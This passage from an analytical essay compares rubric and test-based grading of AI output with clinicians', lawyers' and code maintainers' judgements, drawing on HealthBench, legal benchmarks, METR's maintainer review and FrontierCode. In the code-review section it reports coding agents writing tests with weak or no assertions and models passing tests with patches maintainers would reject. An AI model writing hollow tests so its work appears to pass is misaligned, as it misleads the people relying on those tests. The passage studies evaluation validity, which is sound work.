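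A grader that can look things up should do better, so the researchers built a second checker that splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for each one and uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether the results support it. They tried it on 380 pairs that the HealthBench rubrics had scored as ties. The checker picked out the injected error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and labelled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubrics had missed.

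The checker also flagged many of the original passages, calling them unsupported in 55.3% of pairs. It flagged 78% of the passages with inserted errors, a difference of about 22 percentage points. It did much better on invented evidence, where it flagged every altered passage and 54.3% of the originals. For wrong thresholds, it flagged about 61% of the altered passages and 53% of the originals, which is hardly a difference with only 36 pairs.

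Nobody verified the original passages, so the checker may have been right to flag some of them. But an average answer contained about 32 claims, so even if the checker wrongly flagged only one in ten, a clinician would have about three false alarms to investigate per answer. Farrow and colleagues treat the checker as a prototype and suggest that a curated medical library might work better than Google, but they couldn't afford to test this.

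### What a good total can hide

A rubric with the right items can still mislead if its total score mixes trivial and vital ones. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, review a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 rubric items. Leading models met between 80% and 90% of the simple, low-stakes items, but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those the clinicians considered essential for safety. More than half of the essential items were not met by any model.

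Suppose a rubric has 40 low-stakes items and 10 essential ones, and a model meets 85% of the first group and 37% of the second. It meets 75% of the items overall. If the essential items carry 5 points each and the others 1, the score drops to 58%, but neither figure shows that the model missed most of the items whose omission could hurt somebody. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any answer that misses a safety-critical item, so that points elsewhere can't make up for it. The essential items may have been harder to meet, and five deliberately difficult scenarios can't show how models do on ordinary questions.

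Jiang and colleagues also describe work by Ruan and colleagues on long expert tasks in nine fields, including medicine. On average, models addressed over two-thirds of the topics on the experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to whether the content was accurate.

### Rubric scores and physicians' scores

The case for rubrics is stronger when the alternative is an LLM grader without one. For LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues compared both with physicians on 50 cases. GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores when it used a rubric, and 0.26 when it rated the answers for general quality without one. Without a rubric, it tended to give high scores to poor answers, which Yan and colleagues attribute partly to a preference for longer answers and partly to insensitivity to safety hazards.

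With 50 cases, both figures are imprecise. The approximate 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric and −0.02 to 0.50 for the unaided grader. The rubric is probably better, but how much better is uncertain.

The design of the comparison also favours the rubric. The two physicians scored the answers against the same rubric items that the LLM used, and Yan and colleagues report no separate holistic judgement. Only the grader with the rubric was therefore doing the same task as the physicians. The 0.54 is mainly evidence that an LLM can apply the rubric somewhat as a physician would. On individual items, the LLM's agreement with the physicians was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians.

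The physicians did check the items, and judged 96% and 91% of them accurate and relevant. These ratings support the items included in the rubrics but don't show whether important ones are missing. LiveMedBench builds each rubric from a verified physician's forum advice, keeping only what fits the theme of the case. If the theme is emergency referral, for instance, it discards long-term dietary advice. This keeps the rubric focused, but the rubric could then fail to penalize a dangerous recommendation about diet.

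This explains how the same benchmark can have a correlation of 0.54 with physicians and still give tied scores to 76.6% of Farrow and colleagues' pairs. If a physician and an LLM both mark only the listed items, they will agree about an answer whose fault isn't on the list, as with the reply about the tablets.

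## Law: itemised criteria and lawyers' assessments

Lawmakers can fix a requirement in advance or leave it to somebody's judgement afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know what it forbids before they set out. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable after hearing what happened. Rules seldom fit their purpose exactly. The speed limit is over-inclusive because it forbids a careful driver from doing 75 on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it allows another driver to do 65 in thick fog. If the limit were a rule check for safe driving, the first driver would be a false fail and the second a false pass.

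A rubric is a rule in this sense, and an expert's holistic judgement applies a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. A rule is therefore most likely to be worth writing when it will govern many cases, as a benchmark's rubric does. People are also more likely to comply with a rule because they can find out more easily what it requires, but this is an advantage only if it requires the right things.

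*General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) returns to Kaplow's distinction between how detailed a law is and when someone supplies the detail. A legislature could set lower speed limits in advance for fog, ice and school hours, while a judge deciding afterwards could apply a very crude idea of reasonableness. Some of the poor fit that people blame on rules therefore comes from the rules being too simple, and more detail would reduce it. More detail can also improve a rubric, but only for circumstances its author thinks of, whereas a judge can also take account of something nobody anticipated.

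### Why the US Supreme Court wrote no checklist for defence lawyers

In *Strickland v Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when a defence lawyer's work is inadequate. The U.S. Constitution gives defendants a right to effective counsel, but the court had never set a general test for it. David Washington had pleaded guilty to murder in Florida and been sentenced to death. He argued that his lawyer had prepared badly for the sentencing hearing, for example by not asking for a psychiatric report.

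Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, gave the test two parts. The lawyer's work must have fallen below what is reasonable under prevailing professional norms, and there must be a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the errors. Washington lost on both. The majority declined to list what a competent lawyer does. O'Connor reasoned that no set of detailed rules could allow for the variety of situations defence lawyers face, or for the range of legitimate ways to defend the same client. FindLaw's *Sixth Amendment Right to Effective Assistance of Counsel* says effective assistance "is not limited to a single path". Detailed rules would also restrict lawyers' independence in choosing tactics. A court could use the bar association's published standards only as a guide.

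O'Connor also worried that detailed guidelines could distract lawyers from defending their clients vigorously. This objection is separate from that of poor fit, because even a well-designed checklist might change how people work, as it did with medical students.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought that telling lawyers to be reasonable told them almost nothing, and that courts would apply such a loose test inconsistently or hardly at all. He believed uniform standards could cover parts of the job, such as applying for bail, conferring with the client and objecting in time to a judge's errors. These are good candidates for necessary requirements, since a lawyer who never speaks to the client has almost certainly done a bad job. Meeting them doesn't guarantee good work, though, because a lawyer can confer with a client for an hour and still miss the alibi.

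### When a policy counts as proof

People can still replace an open standard with a checklist of their own. American law forbids employers to discriminate, and employers responded by adopting anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), studied how judges treated these measures in federal employment cases from 1965 to 1999. The measures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and then in court, where judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from their existence. Judges were most likely to do this when ruling on something about the organisation that they couldn't observe directly.

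A grievance procedure may well reduce discrimination. But a judge who asks only whether one exists is applying a one-item rule check, and an employer can pass it with a procedure under which no employee ever wins. The law in these cases was a standard, but discrimination is hard to observe, which made a visible substitute attractive. Evaluators of AI systems can't observe safety directly either, so they have the same reason to accept substitutes.

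### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lawyers judge AI-written legal work better by scoring it against a rubric or by comparing two pieces and choosing the better one. The researchers built the differences in quality into the work themselves, because neither method could serve as the standard for judging the other. Court results were also unsuitable as a standard, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

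The study used 30 tasks from a set compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. One is to outline a reply brief, and another is to identify the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of varying the answers' quality and found this one realistic.

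The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each of the three levels. The lawyer either scored all three with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task or chose the better answer in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Paired comparisons | Rubric scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
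| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Share of individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.5 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

Comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubrics on both measures and took less than half the time, although Kaplow expects rules to take less effort to apply. Rubrics save time when a machine marks the answers, but these lawyers had to check up to 26 items for each answer.

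The gap between the methods is very large on the first measure and modest on the second, partly because guessing scores 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Rescaling the second measure so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1 changes 0.669 to 0.34 and 0.542 to 0.08.

Most of the rest comes from pooling. The rank correlation describes the combined opinion of all the lawyers who judged a task with one method, about 17 on average, while the second measure describes one lawyer's judgement. Suppose 17 lawyers vote independently on a pair, and each has a 67% chance of picking the higher-level answer. The chance that the majority picks it is

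$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.67^k\,0.33^{17-k} \approx 0.93.$$

If each lawyer has a 54% chance of being right, the majority is right about 63% of the time. The real results were close to this model. Pooled comparisons put neighbouring levels in the right order 88% of the time, while pooled rubric scores did so 57% of the time. With only three levels to rank, a single swap of neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so fairly few mistakes separate a high average correlation from a poor one.

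The 0.669 is therefore the relevant figure for a law firm that asks one lawyer to compare two memos, and it means the lawyer will choose against the intended order about one time in three. The 0.908 applies to a benchmark that uses a panel. As Yang and colleagues point out, pooling can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things, because averaging more lawyers' scores still produces the wrong order.

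These rubrics barely distinguished the levels. Answers from two different levels earned the same score on a positive item about three-quarters of the time. "Excellent" answers earned more points than "good" ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. Yet in a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities that the researchers had varied, mostly completeness.

### The longer answer usually won

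The intended order had a serious flaw as a reference standard, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A program that always chose the longer answer would have scored 0.993 on the second measure, far above the lawyers' score.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer. Across 300 judgements, the share favouring the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

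To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L$ = 0.133, which leaves $Q$ = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing. With lengths balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not much better than the 54.2% from rubric scores. This comparison is only rough, because the 300 pairs weren't a random sample and length may have affected the rubric scores as well.

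The 66% may not be a bias. A memo that covers more exceptions is longer as a result, and the new answers may have gained substance as well as length. But the experiment can't separate useful length from padding, so the headline result of 0.908 is weaker evidence for lawyers' holistic judgement than it appears.

Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level answer 74% of the time, while those with 20 or more years chose it only 56% of the time. The senior group had just seven members, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is not, either the senior lawyers were worse judges or the intended order was a poor guide to what experienced lawyers value.

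The way the researchers set memo quality also limits what can be concluded from the study. Their prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. The prompts may also have left stylistic cues that a reader could notice without following the argument. The study tested only one set of rubrics, and a better set might have performed much better.

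LLM graders had the same difficulty with these rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 favoured the higher-level answer in only 42.7% of rubric comparisons, worse than guessing, because of the deductions. Average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 10.3 for excellent ones, but average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, perhaps because longer answers give graders more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the human scores.

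None of this makes comparison a substitute for a pass mark, and clinicians' preferences proved a poor guide to safety.

### Graders that fail useful answers and pass bad ones

A grader can also be much harsher than lawyers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. For 350 of the questions that needed a written answer, GPT-5.4 was the rubric grader. It split an expert's reference answer into separate ideas, checked which of them the model's answer covered or contradicted, examined the citations, and scored legal adequacy from 1 to 5. A legal expert, helped by two students who checked each citation, then scored 323 of these cases without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name.

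The grader judged 8.8% of the answers (about 28) useful to a practising lawyer, while the human team judged 41.8% (about 135) useful. The grader therefore missed roughly four in five of the answers the humans found useful.

The difference looked much smaller on the 1-to-5 scale, where the grader's average was 2.32 and the humans' was 2.85. Their scores were close at the extremes, but the grader marked middling answers down by about a point. The line between useful and useless probably falls in that middle range, so a small shift in scores there changes many verdicts. The shift hardly affected the order of the models, and the rank correlation between the grader and the humans was 0.88. The grader is therefore a reasonable guide to which model is best, but it doesn't reliably show whether a lawyer could use the answer.

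One likely cause is that the grader worked from a single reference answer. Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring can give too little credit to valid answers phrased differently. The one small human team may also have been generous, and the study had no second panel to check it against. The result also depends on what the team meant by "useful". The grader found that only 53.2% of the laws the models cited were correct, and the human team largely confirmed its findings of bad citations. A lawyer can still use a draft with a wrong article number, because she will look it up. A tenant who relies on the same answer in a dispute with a landlord probably won't, so the answer can be adequate for the lawyer but not for the tenant.

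The study also tested a cheaper automatic measure, which scores how directly an answer addresses the question. Every model did well on it, but across 11,055 answers its correlation with factual correctness was only 0.08, so answers that scored higher were hardly more likely to be correct.

In Poland, an LLM grader made the opposite mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts, which includes writing a judgment. Although the grader had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave three judgments written by the models 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl (2026) reports these marks in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers.

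Three judgments are far too few to estimate a false-pass rate, but a grader that had both the criteria and the right answer still missed what the committee thought decisive. Nagl notes that some German writers on legal exams want each marking sheet to specify in advance which errors are fatal. This might help, but examiners disagree about which errors are fatal, and nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the Polish errors.

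### What the legal graders were compared with

Nagl lists 19 studies of automatic graders for written legal answers. Researchers compared 18 of the graders with some kind of human judgement and one only with other LLMs. The comparisons with human judgement vary widely. One used the official scores of three Brazilian candidates, all of whom had passed. Others used a single professor's grades, the average of a panel, or experts' ranking of whole systems. Seven of the 19 studies give no figure for how well the human graders agree with themselves or each other. The list also leaves out some benchmarks that publish no agreement figures.

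The choice of human standard matters because legal experts disagree a lot, and a grader that matches one expert has matched only that person's opinion. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a marking guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 mock exam scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

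Points schemes narrow these differences, and Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task improves agreement between LLM and human graders more than anything else does. On four American law school finals, for example, GPT-5's grades were closer to the professors' when it had the professor's rubric. Nagl recommends rubrics as the default where somebody must justify a grade, because a candidate can contest a decision on a stated item. He would leave the final grade to an examiner who has read the script. He notes that he works on rubric graders himself.

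None of the 19 studies tested how a grader treats a defensible answer that differs from the model solution. This is a serious gap, because German law forbids examiners from marking such an answer wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Nagl gives an example that is hard to grade with any points scheme. The first step of a question is worth four points and the second six, but the second arises only if the candidate answers "yes" to the first. A candidate who argues well for "no" has nothing left to discuss and scores 4 out of 10. Scaling the four points up to full marks would over-reward a shorter piece of work. The examiner has to decide what the answer is worth, because the list of items doesn't determine it.

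LLM graders may be particularly poor at recognising minority views. In a Thai study, examiners disagreed about how to grade answers on a matter the regulations didn't settle. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading.

### Agreement on the items

Lawyers and LLMs often agree well when they mark answers against the same list of criteria. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a benchmark built from 24,406 Korean court judgments. An LLM turned each judgment into a tree of the issues the parties argued and the court decided. The tested model receives the facts and predicts the court's order. It earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for raising the issues on the tree and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did.

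Two groups of lawyers scored answers to 44 problems. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. Agreement between the stronger LLM graders and the lawyers ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. These figures are for total scores, and half the points depend on whether the answer predicts the court's order, which leaves graders little to disagree about. On individual issues, the LLM whose marks the researchers examined was more lenient than the lawyers because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the correct one.

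Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put more work into the items themselves in *LEXRUBRIC*. Three legal experts worked on each of 872 Chinese legal questions, at a total cost of about $154,000, and the benchmark includes 649 questions with 12,337 items. An LLM grader agreed with experts on 79.4% of items (kappa 0.59) and ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order as the experts did.

The researchers refined the rubrics in a way that makes the results harder to interpret. They scored answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family, and reviewed any rubric that failed to separate the models or ranked a smaller one above a larger one. Experts approved each revision, and the researchers dropped questions that still separated the models poorly. This removes vague items, but it could also remove a question on which the large model really does give worse advice.

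Both studies show that an LLM can apply a legal checklist roughly as a lawyer would. As with the tablets rubric, such agreement does not reveal construct underrepresentation. If a rubric for a memo about a leaking roof leaves out the deadline for suing the builder, a lawyer and an LLM grader can agree on every item and the client can still lose her claim. Adding an item about the deadline would not change their agreement on the other items.

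LEGIT has a gap of this kind by design, because its items come from what the court discussed. An answer gets no credit for a sound argument that neither side raised, and it is not penalised for inventing a precedent if it raises the listed issues and decides them correctly.

Studies that asked people for more than item marks found much larger disagreements with the grader. The Polish committee gave its own grades, and the Colombian team judged whether a lawyer could use the answer. Their verdicts differed greatly from the grader's, but in opposite directions. The experts who checked the graders for LEGIT and LexRubric marked only the listed items. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is safe to use unsupervised in high-stakes legal decisions.

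## Code review: passing tests and maintainers' decisions

Code is the most favourable case for rule checks because, unlike a legal memo, a program can be run to see whether it works. Someone who wants to change an open-source project on GitHub submits a pull request, which contains a set of edits, called a patch, and a description of them. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the patch into the main code, asks for changes or closes the request. Researchers can therefore compare test results with decisions already made by the people who will have to maintain the code.

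### What tests check and what maintainers weigh

A test of a function that cuts up text might use it to take the first three letters of "hello" and check that the result is "hel". Programmers call this check an assertion. Without one, a test passes whenever the code runs without crashing.

Coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code on their own, often write tests with weak assertions or none. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 sets of changes that five agents made to test files. In 80.2% of them, the agent added no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that some result exists. This figure probably overstates the problem, because an agent that edits an existing file may leave good assertions elsewhere in it. In newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Passing tests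 are therefore weak evidence that code works when the same agent wrote both. SWE-bench, the benchmark of real GitHub bugs, avoids this problem by using tests from the human developers' own fixes.

Even good tests of behaviour leave out much of what a maintainer considers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark built with maintainers. Its graders check whether a patch solves the problem without breaking anything else, comes with meaningful tests, changes only what it needs to, follows the project's conventions and is readable.

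In one of the benchmark's tasks, a single function, LOG_WARNING, is supposed to print all of a project's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others the old way. The output is the same, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file. The benchmark counts this as a reason to reject the patch. Another maintainer might have merged it and tidied it up later.

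### METR's pilot

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with manual reviews on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 submissions, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

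Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the pilot couldn't establish how often passing submissions are inadequate. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough, all four would be inadequate about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work might still have saved time.

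### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for unfair tests. Five models had written the patches, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

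The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, although they may have guessed some from the style. METR made the review more lenient than usual by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests and by telling them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It told them about the grader because the projects' usual automated checks wouldn't run on old versions of the code.

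METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections were therefore probably over minor issues.

A model shouldn't lose marks because reviewers are inconsistent, which is also the reason for correcting correlations for unreliable ratings. METR therefore expresses each model's merge rate as a share of the human one. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

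$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 50\%.$$

The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps can be worked out from the gaps themselves. If $t$ is the test pass rate and $m$ the unadjusted merge rate, both in per cent, then

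$$t - m = 34.9, \qquad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $m$ ≈ 23, so $t$ ≈ 58. The models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues but wrote a patch a maintainer would merge on only about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept one bad patch in ten, and all the human patches are good. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% then has a true share of good patches of

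$$\frac{0.34 - 0.10}{0.68 - 0.10} \approx 41\%,$$

not 50%, so the real gap would be larger than the adjusted one. An error in the other direction is also possible. The human patches were already part of the projects, and a maintainer who recognised one may have been more inclined to accept it. The true baseline would then be below 68% and the gap smaller.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its approximate 95% interval is 54% to 80%, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 with a baseline of 80%. The gap is therefore probably real, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

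The gap also varied between projects. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its large gap may reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

The choice of standard matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters often use a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests decided success, and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

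Evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference.

### Whether maintainers only object to style

METR's maintainers could reject a patch for its code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing in its core function, meaning that it didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs. They gave each of these reasons for rejecting some patches that had passed the tests. The rejections therefore can't all be dismissed as fussiness about style, because a patch that doesn't fix the reported problem is a false pass even for a developer who cares only whether the code works.

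The reply is more accurate for some models than for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing patches with faults in their core function. The next model, Claude Opus 4, improved mainly by producing patches with only quality problems where earlier patches would have failed the tests. GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code.

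METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. A misplaced comment or an ugly variable name presumably wouldn't keep a patch below 80%, but the models' scores under this standard were still only about half their test scores.

Complaints about quality aren't all trivial either. The split warning messages in the LOG_WARNING task can cause problems when somebody changes the function, even though they look like a matter of style. Whether that matters depends on what the code is for. A scientist who needs a script to run once may have no reason to care, and a good set of tests could be enough for her. The maintainer of a library that thousands of other programs depend on has to think about the next ten years of changes.

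METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. Contributors had that chance with most of the human patches behind the 68% baseline. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study used only one set of tools for running the agents.

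The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the maintainers' results don't measure current models. Some newer evidence comes from outside code review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Models with high benchmark scores can therefore still do inadequate work, although we can't tell from Hong's result how often a maintainer would now reject a patch that passes its tests.

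### Tests that fail good code

METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, which assumed that the tests never failed a valid patch. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample wasn't random, but allowing for false fails at this rate hardly changed the results. Other benchmarks have had less screening.

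OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision. This process classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each suspicious task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

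Many of the faults cause false fails. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions don't mention, so a working solution can fail. For instance, a test might call a function by the name its original author chose, and so fail an identical function with a different name. OpenAI attributes this to how the tests were written. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to allow for other solutions. The model doesn't have access to the discussion or the tests.

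The audit also found tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so pass incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-led review did so for 4.1%. The difference suggests that careful reviewers can disagree about how much a test should cover.

A benchmark score can be too high as well as too low, so raising every model's score isn't enough to correct for broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than 70%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. They may be benefiting from lenient tests or guessing the unstated details correctly. They may also have seen the original solutions in training, a problem that OpenAI had already found with SWE-bench Verified. The total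 score doesn't show whether strict tests lower it more than lenient tests and leaked solutions raise it.

OpenAI has an interest in the result, because strict tests also lower its own models' scores. But it also reported lenient tests, which inflate those scores, and the engineers found more lenient tests than OpenAI's own process did.

### FrontierCode's mixture of tests and rubrics

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the LOG_WARNING task, is an attempt to reduce both kinds of error. The company Cognition launched it in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote them for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues combine several ways of grading a patch:

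- Tests check what the code does. For some complex tasks, an LLM first adapts the tests to the names and wording that the patch uses.
- The agent's own tests run on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. If they pass there, they don't detect the bug.
- Programs check the formatting and whether the patch changes more than it needs to.
- An LLM grader judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written instructions.

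The maintainer marks each rubric item as a blocker or a non-blocker. Missing a blocker would stop a merge, and a patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the items it meets. A patch that meets every blocker and earns 70% of the weight scores 0.7, but it would score 0 if it also broke an existing feature. Tidy code therefore can't make up for a serious fault, though it could in an ordinary weighted sum.

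Each developer also wrote a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and tried to get it past their own rubric, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric would fail it. Few of the medical or legal rubrics have had a similar direct search for false passes and false fails. Adapting the tests with an LLM adds a new risk, however, because a careless adaptation could make a test accept the bug it was meant to catch.

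Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than its rivals, but they describe the figure inconsistently, once as a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro and once as a reduction in errors of both kinds compared with several benchmarks. The figure comes from their own analysis of agents' attempts. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the analysis. Blind reviews of passing patches by maintainers who hadn't written the rubrics, similar to METR's study, would be more convincing.

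Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) promoted its new model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, a revision of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

The following scores come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder version on 27 October.

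| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

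Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth, which is some evidence against favouritism. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gains from that training seem to have carried over to the new tasks, which makes it less likely that SWE-2 dropped because Cognition had tuned it to the old version.

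A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on other items, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least 45.5%, and is probably higher. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches.

Part of the increase in difficulty comes from items that check for what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the instructions may report a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough agent fixes it in both. These items cover what a good engineer would do without being told, which is close to what separates adequacy from compliance. But they can't catch a fault that no maintainer foresaw.

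### How good the maintainers' standard is

Maintainers also make mistakes. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found subtle cases that the merged code handled badly, and Cognition reported one security hole to the affected project.

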